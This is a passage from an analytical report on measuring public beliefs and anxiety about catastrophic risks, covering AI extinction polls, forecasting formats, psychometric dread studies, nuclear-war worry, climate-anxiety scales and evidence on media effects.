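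| Group and format | Median chance of human extinction by 2100 | Median chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| College graduates, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The estimated chance of extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the estimate fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. With a world population of eight billion, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 15 million to about 530.

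This makes it very hard to say whether the public exaggerates the danger. If the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is the benchmark, the graduates overestimated the risk about fivefold when it was measured in percentages and underestimated it more than 100,000-fold when it was measured in odds. Critics of alarmist coverage and campaigners against complacency could both find support in the same sample.

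The graduates' median for AI was 40% of their median for all causes in the first format and 50% in the second. They seem to have had a reasonably stable view of how much of the danger comes from AI, but not of how large the danger is.

The percentages also had problems. The public's median estimate of the chance of extinction through nuclear war was 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. A constant risk that came to 1% over the eight years to 2030 would reach about 3.5% by 2050. Medians don't have to be consistent in the way one person's estimates should be, but the most likely explanation is that many people wrote 1% to mean "very unlikely", whatever the deadline.

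### Examples or odds

The follow-up introduced the odds format and added examples of very rare events, which may have acted as anchors (numbers that pull later estimates towards them). Either change could have caused the drop.

There is direct evidence that the anchors affect people's answers. The institute ran a further survey without the rarest examples, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several people then chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was less likely than anything else on the list. If so, their answers show where they rank extinction but don't measure how likely they think it is.

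The format probably matters as well. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three studies in which people estimated the likelihood of rare hazards on different scales, such as "1 in X" and "X in 100,000". The scale strongly affected the estimates. Comparison risks did not reduce this effect, but they did make gross overestimates of rare events less common. The scale and comparison risks can therefore both influence estimates, and the tournament's result may well combine the two effects.

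Neither the limits of a percentage scale nor a few absurdly low answers can explain why the median differed by a factor of 750,000. The graduates' median for extinction by AI by 2030 was 0.001%, so at least half of them could express a chance that small as a percentage. At least half the answers in the follow-up were 1 in 15 million or lower, which is too many to come from a small group. Small groups can matter in a related setting, where people judge an outcome less likely after learning the small probability of each path leading to it. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed experiments of this kind and found that a small group with extremely low answers had produced much of the effect.

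To separate the two causes, a study would need to randomly assign respondents to four groups, so that they give their estimates as either percentages or odds, and either with or without examples. Ideally, some of the examples would be common events, to test whether these raise the estimates.

### Whether experts are immune

Nobody had tried the odds format on the experts or superforecasters by September 2024, according to Karger. An institute employee, commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but a smaller effect could still be large. If the experts' 3% for AI fell by a factor of only 10,000, it would become 3 in a million.

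The format of a question affects AI experts' answers too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey in which researchers asked some AI specialists for the year by which a development would have a 50% chance of happening, and others for the probability that it would happen by a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent but consistently produced different forecasts, so the researchers averaged over them. The tournament's participants had also seen earlier estimates of the risk from AI in their background material, including one of 5%, so they too may have had anchors, though much higher ones than the probability for lightning.

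The institute later scored forecasts on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both clearly beat the educated public, though both had underestimated progress in AI. This is a good reason to trust them over the public on what will happen in three years, but a much weaker reason to trust either group's figure for 2100. Karger and colleagues stress that even skilled forecasters are limited in predicting unprecedented events.

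Research on better formats has started with dangers for which statistics exist. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger remembered as correct. Examples therefore don't always lower people's estimates or make them less accurate.

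Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was by then leading a large experiment along these lines. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate low-probability forecasts than others, though Karger was not yet sure the result would hold. Even if it does, a format that improves forecasts about bee stings may not improve forecasts about extinction from AI.

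A survey experiment on media coverage can still show that an article raised perceived probability if everybody answers in the same format, because the format affects both the treatment and control groups. But it can't show that the article pushed people's estimates above the level the evidence warrants, because the numbers they report depend partly on the format.

### Polls on AI and human survival

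Most figures on public opinion about AI come from polls that record answers in words rather than numbers. Three of these polls seem to show steadily growing alarm. In October 2025, 53% of Americans in a YouGov poll for Yahoo thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, as Android Central reported. In mid-September 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate risk in a Public First poll for *Politico*, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). At the end of that month, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned.

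Older polls do not fit the pattern. More than three years before *Politico*, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported a similar figure. When YouGov repeated one question in the same words, the share of concerned Americans fell from 46% in 2023 to 36% in late 2024 (published by MarketingProfs). The table shows what people were judging in each case.

| Poll | Statement or possibility | Answers counted | Share |
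|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI could threaten civilisation | Believe it | 61% |
| YouGov, 2023 | AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth | Very or somewhat concerned about the possibility | 46% |
| YouGov, late 2024 | The same | The same | 36% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI will destroy humanity | Very or somewhat likely | 53% |
| *Politico*, September 2026 | Advanced AI could destroy humanity | Risk almost certain, large or moderate | 63% |
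| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

The higher percentages are for statements that are easier to accept. A person who answered "likely" in YouGov's October 2025 poll had to expect AI to destroy humanity. Quinnipiac's respondents only had to be concerned that future systems "could potentially" threaten survival. *Politico*'s question falls in between, but "moderate risk" is not a probability either. People may call a 1% chance of everyone dying a large risk because the outcome would be so bad.

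The choice of which answers to add together matters just as much. In *Politico*'s poll, 17% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% a small one and 7% none. An editor could truthfully report that 78% of Americans see some risk, that 63% see at least a moderate one, or that only 17% think it almost certain. Landymore's (2026) headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, went further than any of these, since the figures he reported measure how large people think the risk is, not whether they are terrified.

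In the October 2025 poll, "likely" may not have meant "more likely than not". 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it, but 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If the same people judged both statements, at least 24% must have called both likely. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and if they are mutually exclusive, they cannot both have a probability above 50%. Those respondents may have used "somewhat likely" to mean "possible", or may have agreed with whatever sounded plausible.

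The missing deadline makes that poll even harder to compare with forecasts for 2100. In a follow-up to the tournament, the institute brought together 22 people who were either very concerned or very sceptical about AI. The concerned group put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. For a broader set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years, the figures were 40% and 30%. Someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction this century might therefore still agree that it is fairly likely to cause a disaster eventually.

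Only questions repeated in the same words can show a trend. Concern, as measured by YouGov's repeated question, fell by ten points between 2023 and late 2024, which is too much to put down to sampling error, and YouGov reported that it had risen again during 2025. The row of 53, 63 and 73 does not show this fall and rise. The two September 2026 polls were only about two weeks apart. Opinion may have shifted in that time, but the difference in wording is enough to explain the ten-point gap between them.

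### When the median hides two kinds of answer

Answers to percentage questions about AI are also hard to summarise in one number. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked Americans for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was around 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. A journalist could accurately report either that the typical American sees around a 15% chance of extinction or that more Americans say about 1% than any other number. This gap could arise because many people answered "fifty-fifty", as in the example of 100 imaginary respondents above, or because Americans really are divided between those who dismiss the danger and those who take it seriously.

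The median of 15% is also more than seven times the 2% that the tournament's college graduates gave for the same risk and date. Education may explain part of the difference, though the two surveys probably differed in other ways too. The median seems hard to reconcile with the verbal answers the organisation collected in 2023, when 66% of Americans called extinction by AI within ten years "not at all likely" and 46% said the same about fifty years.

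Another approach is to test whether people think of AI at all. In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. About 9% named AI, against 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. In an earlier YouGov poll that offered a list, about 17% picked AI, even though most respondents seem to have chosen only two causes. Some people evidently find AI a plausible cause once it is mentioned, or were embarrassed to bring it up themselves. Either way, asking directly about extinction by AI will pick up worry or belief that some respondents would not have mentioned unprompted.

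### Belief measured by choices

Survey answers have no financial consequences for the respondent, so economists often prefer to infer beliefs from choices about money. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy describes the usual method. On each line of a list, a person chooses between $10 if an event happens and $10 with a stated probability, which rises from 0% to 100% down the list. If she bets on the event when the alternative is a 30% chance but takes the alternative at 40%, she must think the event's probability is between 30% and 40%.

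Paying people for accurate forecasts fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the money. The tournament's organisers instead tried rewarding people for predicting what superforecasters or experts would say. In a test on short-term questions with 1,500 members of the public, this worked about as well as paying for accuracy, and both worked better than paying nothing. But it gives people no reason to depart from the experts' view when they think the experts are wrong.

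Ned Augenblick and colleagues (2016) avoided the problem more successfully by having people choose a payment date rather than an event. Harold Camping, a Californian radio preacher, had announced that the Rapture would take place on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that day, the researchers offered his followers either $5 immediately or a larger sum, up to $500, about four weeks later. A follower who was sure of the prophecy would have no use for money after the date. For comparison, they made the same offers to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ's return but did not accept Camping's date.

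Nearly all the followers took the $5 now, even when the alternative was $500 later. The Adventists were mostly willing to wait for a modest increase, much like participants in other experiments on patience. If a person values money in proportion to its amount and is otherwise willing to wait a month, she would choose $5 now over $500 later only if she thought her chance of being able to use the later payment was below 1%. Her belief in the prophecy would therefore be above 99%.

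The samples were small, and a follower might have refused the $500 because accepting it would have felt like a betrayal of the faith, whatever she privately believed. Still, the comparison makes ordinary impatience or general religious belief an unlikely explanation. It also shows that some people who predict the end of the world mean it literally, which a survey alone could not have established.

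The method works much worse for people who think a catastrophe is possible but not imminent. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade works out to only about 0.08% in any four-week period. Someone with that belief, and no other reason to prefer money sooner, should accept $5.01 next month instead of $5 today. Over ten years, they should want about $111 in place of $100 now, or interest of roughly 1% a year. People's patience varies by far more than that, so a researcher could hardly distinguish this person from someone who has never heard of the risk.

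## Measuring dread, worry and anxiety

People can think a catastrophe fairly likely and still hardly worry about it, as Fiske found with nuclear war, so researchers have to measure feelings separately from probability estimates. They use rating scales, questions about worry and lists of symptoms. The results can vary as confusingly as those estimates do, mainly because surveys use "fear", "concern" and "anxiety" to mean different things.

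### The psychometric approach

In the 1970s, psychologists in Oregon wanted to explain why the public feared some technologies, such as nuclear power, more than others that killed far more people. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked members of the League of Women Voters and their husbands to rate 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, on nine seven-point scales. Some scales concerned familiarity, such as whether the risk was new and whether scientists understood it. Others concerned the harm, such as whether it killed many people at once and whether a careful person could avoid it.

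The researchers averaged the ratings to give each hazard one score per scale, then calculated how strongly the scales were correlated across the 30 hazards. They then used factor analysis, which replaces a set of correlated scales with a few underlying dimensions, and found that two dimensions were enough. A hazard scores high on "dread" if people see it as catastrophic, fatal and frightening at gut level, and high on "unknown" if it seems new, delayed in its effects and poorly understood. This method is called the psychometric approach.

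Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) extended this work to 81 hazards and 18 characteristics and found much the same two dimensions. The more laypeople dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more they wanted it regulated. Experts' judgements of risk mostly followed the number of deaths per year.

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. They ranked the hazards by risk in much the same order as the original participants (the correlation was 0.83), and dread and uncertainty still explained the order. The average ratings for nuclear power and driving show how the two differ.

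| What a score of 7 means | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| People have great dread of it | 5.28 | 2.56 |
| It kills large numbers at once | 5.97 | 4.10 |
| A mishap is certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 |
| Skill or care can avert the harm | 2.19 | 4.41 |
| The risk is old and familiar | 3.73 | 5.70 |
| The harm comes later | 4.39 | 2.23 |
| Science does not know the risk | 2.47 | 2.15 |

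Nuclear power had the highest dread score of all 30 hazards and the lowest score for control. Participants also rated it as more "unknown" than driving, mainly because it seemed newer and its harm seemed to take longer to appear. They thought science understood the two about equally well. A separate group judged the risk of dying from each hazard on a scale that set the least risky item at 10. Nuclear power averaged 64 and motor vehicles 50, although road accidents killed more than 30,000 Americans that year.

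Dread did not lead to demands for safety in the way Slovic's results would suggest. On average, the participants who had judged the risks wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer but nuclear power only 2.5 times safer. They rated handguns the riskiest hazard, yet on average considered that risk about acceptable. The group had only 33 people, so a few very large answers could have raised the figure for motor vehicles. But across all 30 hazards, perceived risk did not correlate significantly with the wish to reduce it, whereas it had in 1978.

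The wording of the dread scale also limits what it can show. Participants rate whether a risk is one that "people have learned to live with" or one that people greatly dread, so they report how they think people in general feel. Someone who is relaxed about nuclear power could still give it a 7 for dread.

AI was on neither list of 30. Later surveys, such as *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), have people rate AI's risks, benefits and value, but these ratings don't place it on the two dimensions. Judging by the wording of the scales, an AI takeover would score close to the maximum for dread, since it would be catastrophic and out of any individual's control. It would also score high on "unknown", because it is new and scientists disagree about it. A spam filter would score low on dread. Ratings of "AI" therefore depend on what the participant has in mind. *Rethinking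 AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) deals with this by asking people how concerned they are about 12 named risks and, separately, how risky ten concrete applications seem.

### Sjöberg's objection to averaging

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the approach looks much more successful than it is because it analyses averages. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), he estimated that the model explains only about a fifth of the variation in individuals' risk ratings, whereas analyses of averages typically put the figure at well over half.

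Averaging alone can produce a gap of that size. Suppose everyone perceives dread alike, and it accounts for 20% of the variation in individual ratings, while personal quirks account for the other 80%. If one person's quirks are unrelated to another's, averaging over 75 people divides the quirks' variance by 75, reducing it from 80 to about 1.1. Dread then accounts for 20 parts out of 21.1, or 95% of the variation in the averages, but still only 20% of the variation in individual ratings.

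Defenders of the approach reply that Sjöberg confuses the question of why the public judges hazards differently with the question of why people differ in their judgements. Averages are the right data for the first question. Using individual ratings can also cause a fairly small loss of explanatory power if the analysis still compares hazards. With ratings of ecological hazards, for example, the loss was much smaller than critics usually report, and the hazards' average scores predicted individuals' judgements reasonably well.

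This reply answers the objection to the map of hazards, but the complaint about media coverage concerns individuals. Knowing that people dread nuclear power more than driving on average is little help in predicting which readers dread it or what those readers will do. Individuals vary a lot; Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants reached only 0.28 on a 0-to-1 measure of agreement when they rated dread.

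The same confusion of levels may explain why studies disagree about whether people see useful technologies as safer. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes this as a consistent pattern, but Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such relationship across their 30 hazards. In their study, one group rated the risks and another rated the benefits, so the design could not detect individuals who think a technology is both dangerous and useless.

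### Nuclear concern and nuclear despair

Worry does not always rise and fall with perceived probability, either over time or from one person to another. Every spring from 1976 to 1982, Jerald Bachman and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 American students in their last year of high school. Beardslee (1986) reports in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* that the share of boys who often worried about the chance of nuclear war rose from 7.2% to 31.2%. The share who agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would "probably be the fate of all mankind within my lifetime" rose from 23.1% to 35.3%. The first share more than quadrupled, while the second grew by only about half. In 1976, at least 15% of the boys must have expected annihilation without often worrying about nuclear war.

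Diamond and Bachman (1986) used surveys of high school seniors from 1975 to 1984 to separate nuclear concern from nuclear despair, which others had lumped together as "nuclear anxiety". According to Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, they defined concern mainly by how often a student worried about nuclear war, and despair as thinking that annihilation was likely and that humanity would probably not survive.

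Concern and despair were uncorrelated, and they were associated with nearly opposite attitudes to life. Concerned students tended to be interested in government and willing to take part in politics. Despairing students took little interest in either, distrusted institutions, and were more likely to feel worthless and dissatisfied with life. If a scale added the two together, "nuclear anxiety" could easily appear unrelated to political activity, because the two relationships would cancel out.

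Other surveys from the period also found that worry was not associated with helplessness. In California, the teenagers who worried most about nuclear war scored better on self-esteem and adjustment, and were more hopeful that people could prevent it. In Toronto, students who felt fear every day thought more about their own future and believed more in their political influence than other students. These findings are a reason to hesitate before treating a high level of worry as harm. However, worry was not harmless for everyone, since 16% of the Toronto students had sought counselling or advice at school for worries about nuclear war.

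None of these surveys can show whether despair about nuclear war or unhappiness came first. A student who already felt worthless might have found it easy to believe that humanity was finished. If so, the despair would be partly a symptom of the unhappiness, and more cheerful news would do little to relieve it.

### Open and closed questions

When pollsters in the 1980s asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country today, surprisingly few said nuclear war. *The Perceived Threat of Nuclear War, Salience, and Open Questions* (Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick, 1986) compared open questions, which people answer in their own words, with closed ones, which offer a list, to find out why. Open questions favor salient problems, meaning those that come readily to mind. People may think nuclear war is by far the worst thing that could happen and still answer "unemployment", because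 they deal with unemployment every week. The phrase "facing the country today" also prompts people to name current problems rather than possible future ones.

Closed questions have the opposite weakness, because listing a problem can make it look prominent. Schuman and Scott (1987) showed this with four problems, including pollution and the quality of public schools. Only 2.4% of respondents named any of the four in answer to an open question, but 60% chose one when the question listed them, although respondents were free to name something else.

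The surveys of young people that Beardslee reviewed differ in the same way.

| Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 356 students, Chicago area, 1983–84 | Open: problems facing the world | About a fifth raised nuclear war or nuclear energy |
| 6,851 aged 12–18, Finland | Open: three main fears | 81% named war |
| Over 1,000 students, Toronto, 1984 | Open: three greatest worries | 51% named war and peace, the most common answer |
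| The same Toronto students | Closed: rate nine worries | 63% rated nuclear war very important, second to a parent's death |
| 913 students, California, 1983 | Closed: rate 20 worries | 58% worried or very worried, third after a parent's death and bad grades |

Open questions did not always produce lower figures. People are more likely to mention war when asked for three fears than when asked for a single top problem, and "war" is a broader answer than "nuclear war". The Toronto survey is the most informative because the same students answered both kinds of question. War came first when they wrote their own lists, but a parent's death ranked above it when the researchers suggested that fear. Presumably the students had already feared their parents' deaths but had not thought of that as the sort of worry to list in a survey.

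When a questionnaire is solely about nuclear war, respondents can tell which answers interest the researchers. Beardslee made this criticism of his own early study with John Mack, in which they asked 1,143 students only about nuclear war. Later researchers hid their nuclear questions among others about school, jobs and health.

### Climate-anxiety scales

Climate researchers have gone further than nuclear researchers did in trying to measure symptoms. Clayton and Karazsia (2020) introduced the most widely used scale in *Development and Validation of a Measure of Climate Change Anxiety*. People answer its 13 items on a five-point scale from "never" to "almost always". Eight items cover effects on thoughts and emotions, such as trouble sleeping or concentrating because of climate change. The other five cover effects on daily functioning, such as finding it hard to have fun with friends or work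 to one's potential.

Nearly all of these items describe impairment, so a person who feels frightened about the climate every day but sleeps well and does her job would get a low score. *The Hogg Eco-Anxiety Scale* (Hogg and colleagues, 2021) would probably register her fear, because four of its 13 items cover feelings such as being nervous or afraid. The rest cover repetitive thinking, disrupted behaviour and anxiety about one's own impact on the planet. The Hogg scale also covers the past two weeks and environmental problems in general, so a person's scores on the two scales are not directly comparable.

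Both produce a score on a continuum, and neither has a natural point at which anxiety begins, so anyone reporting how many people "have climate anxiety" must choose a cut-off. To see how the choice affects the count, suppose 100 people answer four questions about symptoms in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 12.

| Total score | Number of people |
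|---|---|
| 0 | 55 |
| 1–2 | 25 |
| 3–5 | 13 |
| 6–12 | 7 |

If everyone with a score of at least 1 counts as anxious, the prevalence is 45%. If the cut-off is 6, which a person could reach by having two of the symptoms nearly every day, it is 7%. Either figure could appear in a headline about "climate anxiety", but the first measures how many people climate change troubles at all, and the second is closer to how many might need help.

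### Why prevalence runs from a few percent to nearly half

Real surveys differ by about as much. *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman et al., 2021) reports on a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 from each of ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, 75% agreed that the future was frightening, and 56% agreed that humanity was doomed. More than 45% said their feelings about climate change negatively affected their daily life, which is the most quoted figure. The survey also included a question about hesitating to have children.

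*The Prevalence of Climate Change Psychological Distress among American Adults* (Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, 2023) reported a much lower number. It adapted four standard screening questions for anxiety and depression to ask only about symptoms people had because of global warming. About 7% of adults showed at least mild distress, and roughly 3% had scores suggesting potentially serious anxiety.

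A large part of the gap is geographical. In Hickman's survey, around three-quarters of respondents in India and the Philippines reported an effect on daily life, compared with only about 26% in the United States. For the United States alone, the gap is therefore between 26% in Hickman's survey and 7% in Yale's. Age probably explains some of the remaining gap, since Hickman's respondents were all under 26 and Yale's were adults of all ages.

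Differences in the questions must explain much of the remaining gap between the two surveys' results. Hickman's respondents could answer yes if their feelings affected any of a long list of things, including eating, sleep, school, relationships and having fun. They did not have to say how badly or how recently. Someone who couldn't enjoy a hot day in March because they were thinking about global warming could reasonably say yes, but would score zero on Yale's questions if that had happened a month before.

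Yale's lower figures look more clinical, but they also have weaknesses. The original cut-offs were set by comparing people's answers with clinical interviews, and that comparison doesn't validate them once the questions include "because of global warming". Respondents also have to judge what caused their symptoms. A generally anxious person might blame the climate for sleeplessness she would have had anyway, while another might lose sleep over a flood without connecting it to global warming.

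A starting point of 45% is too high for the claim that fear of the future damages people's lives, and 3% may be too low because distress can change a decision without approaching a disorder. For example, a couple may postpone buying a house near the coast without having any symptoms.

### Belief that the world will end

Some surveys measure a stronger belief than the annihilation item from the 1970s did. For *End of world beliefs are common*, Matthew Billet and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,409 Americans from six groups: Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and the nonreligious. About a third agreed that the world would end within their lifetime. A similar share of high school seniors expected annihilation in 1982, but the samples and questions differ too much to establish that nothing has changed.

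The third are not all afraid. According to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, the researchers found that end-of-world beliefs differ along five dimensions:

- how soon the end will come
- how far humans will cause it
- how far God or other supernatural forces will cause it
- how much personal control the believer has over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad

A Christian who looks forward to the Second Coming and a climate activist who expects civilisation to collapse could both agree that the world will end soon, but only the activist would see this as bad news.

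The dimensions predicted how people responded to economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks. People who thought the end of the world was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risks and supported more extreme action. Those who believed the end was under divine control were less likely to support prevention. People with a sense of personal control were more willing to accept drastic government measures.

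These findings count against the common assumption that people who expect the world to end stop caring about the future. But supporting a policy requires no sacrifice from a respondent, and a person could favour drastic action on AI while emptying her pension. The findings are also correlations. They do establish that people expect catastrophe for reasons other than news coverage, including religious teaching, so a large number of survey answers predicting catastrophe is not by itself evidence of a media effect.

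### The Chapman fear survey

Chapman University asks Americans every year how afraid they are of a long list of things, and ranks the fears by the share who say they are "afraid" or "very afraid". In 2026, two fears about AI entered the top ten. Tangermann concluded that people were more scared of AI than of a loved one getting a terminal diagnosis.

Evrim Ağacı's *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!* (2026), a Turkish report on the results, gives 51.9% for AI harming the political process and 51.8% for a loved one becoming seriously ill, a lead of 0.1 percentage points. That is about one person in a sample the size of the 2025 survey's, which had 1,015 respondents and a margin of error of 3.6 points, according to Chapman University's *What Americans Fear Most in 2025* (2025).

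A fear can also move up the rankings while becoming less common. The 2025 figures below come from Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025) and, for biological warfare, from its *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025).

| Fear | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 69.1% | 61.1% |
| US involvement in another world war | 55.3% | 58% |
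| AI harming the political process | No figure | 51.9% |
| A loved one becoming seriously ill | 58.9% | 51.8% |
| A loved one dying | 55.3% | 50.6% |
| Economic or financial collapse | 58.2% | 50.6% |
| Biological warfare | 52.3% | 48.2% |

Five of the six fears with figures for both years fell. If fear of a loved one's illness had stayed at its 2025 level, it would have ranked second in 2026, and AI's effect on politics would have ranked fourth. Fear of biological warfare entered the top ten in 2026 even though the share of people reporting it was four points lower than in 2025, when it ranked outside the top ten. Christopher Bader, who helps lead the survey, nevertheless spoke of an increase in that fear and suggested that it reflected a general sense of uncertainty. The drop could be sampling error, but the figures don't show a rise.

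The AI fears were new to the top ten partly because Chapman added a separate set of AI questions in 2026. It has no earlier figure for fear of AI harming politics, but in 2025 it found that 49.2% were afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) places that fear outside the 2026 top ten, so it can't have exceeded 47.3%, the figure for the fear in tenth place. If the wording stayed the same, the only AI fear that can be compared across the two years fell slightly.

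The ranking also counts how many people are afraid, not how strongly they feel it. A mother terrified of losing her child and a voter uneasy about fake campaign videos each add one to the total for their fear. The reported AI items cover politics, the economy, jobs, the environment and relationships, so they do not measure fear of extinction. The fieldwork took place in the spring, months before the extinction warnings of September 2026.

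The survey shows only that about half of American adults say they are afraid of AI's effects on politics or the economy when a questionnaire asks. Marketplace adds that heavy users of AI were less worried, which might mean that using it is reassuring or that worried people avoid it.

### What AI-anxiety scales measure

Psychologists have also built scales specifically for anxiety about AI. *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale* (Wang and Wang, 2022) describes an influential one, with 21 items answered from 1 to 7. Eight items are about having to learn to use AI, six are about AI replacing workers or making people dependent, and three are about whether humanoid robots are frightening. The remaining four, on misuse, AI getting out of control and robots becoming autonomous, come closest to catastrophe, but none of them mentions human extinction.

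The total score therefore mostly measures anxiety about learning and jobs. A software engineer who is terrified that AI will get out of control, but enjoys learning new tools and isn't worried about work, might give the four relevant items a 7 and the other 17 a 1. She would score 45 out of a possible 147. An office worker who gives a 7 to all 14 items on learning and jobs, and a 1 to the rest, would score 105. The scale would rate him as far more anxious about AI than she is, even though he isn't worried about it getting out of control.

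Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the four parts separately, or by using a scale with a separate component for existential risk. *Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Based on the Integrated Fear Acquisition Theory* (Li and Huang, 2020) lists anxiety about existential risk as one of eight kinds of AI anxiety, along with others such as privacy and job replacement. Without such a breakdown, a correlation between "AI anxiety" and a student's choice of degree would most likely reflect worries about employment.

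General polls, such as Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), don't separate the two either. When surveys ask about particular dangers, catastrophe is rarely the main concern. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported in August 2026 that job replacement was still the leading fear. Commenting on the poll in which 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, told Quinnipiac University Poll that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

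## Whether coverage raises perceived risk and anxiety

Many studies have found that people who take in more bad news are more anxious. Far fewer can show whether the news caused the anxiety, and hardly any of those concern long-run risks.

### Correlations between news use and anxiety

Doomscrolling is the habit of scrolling through bad news for long stretches. Shabahang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 620 students in Iran and 180 in the United States, and found that heavier doomscrollers in both countries reported more existential anxiety. Existential anxiety is unease about matters such as death and the meaning of life, not fear of human extinction, so a student could score high without having read about AI or nuclear war.

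A January 2024 survey of 1,400 American adults comes closer to long-run risks. According to University at Buffalo's *Study links climate anxiety to social media use* (2025), people who used social media more were more distressed about climate change and more likely to believe that it would cause society to collapse. But the researchers asked how much people used social media, not what they saw there, so heavy users may have seen little about climate change. TikTok and Snapchat use had the closest links with belief in collapse, but users of both were also more likely to express scepticism and distrust around climate change, which a simple effect of alarming posts would not explain.

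Alison Holman, Dana Rose Garfin and Roxane Cohen Silver (2014) had a better measure, because they asked about coverage of one event. In the weeks after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, they surveyed 4,675 adults in Boston, New York and the rest of the country. People who had followed the bombing in the media for six or more hours a day in the first week reported more acute stress, such as intrusive thoughts and jumpiness, than people who had been at or near the scene. The researchers adjusted for information on participants' mental health from before the attack, so the heavy viewers were probably not just people who had already been unwell. A story about extinction could easily have a weaker effect, because the bombing had really happened and its coverage included graphic footage.

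### Anxious people look for bad news

Anxiety can also lead people to read more news, so a survey can find more anxiety among doomscrollers even if news has no effect on anxiety. For example, suppose that 100 of 200 students are anxious. If 60 of the anxious students doomscroll, perhaps for reassurance, but only 30 of the calm ones do, then 67% of the doomscrollers are anxious, compared with 36% of the other students.

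Holman and Silver later found signs that distress also leads people to follow more coverage. With Rebecca Thompson and Nickolas Jones (2019), they tracked more than 4,000 Americans for three years after the Boston bombing. Those who had seen the most coverage had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress six months later, and people with more symptoms worried more about future disasters two years after the attack. When a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, those who had worried more followed more of the coverage and again reported more acute stress.

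The order of events supports a cycle in which coverage makes people worry and worried people seek out more coverage. A lasting trait such as an anxious temperament could still cause both the worry and the reading, though. If the pension saver is in such a cycle, reading less might well calm her, even if the news did not frighten her in the first place.

### Three nuclear scares

Studying sudden events, such as a missile crisis, avoids part of this problem because anxious people don't cause them. If fear rises across a whole population as coverage surges, anxious people seeking out news can't explain the rise. But the danger itself usually rises at the same time, so people may be reacting to the danger rather than the coverage.

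The clearest case is October 1962, when President Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, studied people's mood earlier that year and again around the crisis. In a 2003 review of this research and other polls of the time, Tom Smith concluded that Americans followed the crisis closely and worried about war, but that their general wellbeing changed surprisingly little. Because the danger was real, even a large rise in fear would not have been evidence that the media exaggerated it.

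*The Day After* is a better test in this respect because a film does not make nuclear war more likely. About 100 million Americans watched it on ABC on 20 November 1983, and the network set up telephone hotlines with counsellors in case viewers were badly upset. William Adams and colleagues (1986) polled Americans by telephone just before and just after the broadcast and found hardly any change in their opinions. People did think about nuclear war more often afterwards.

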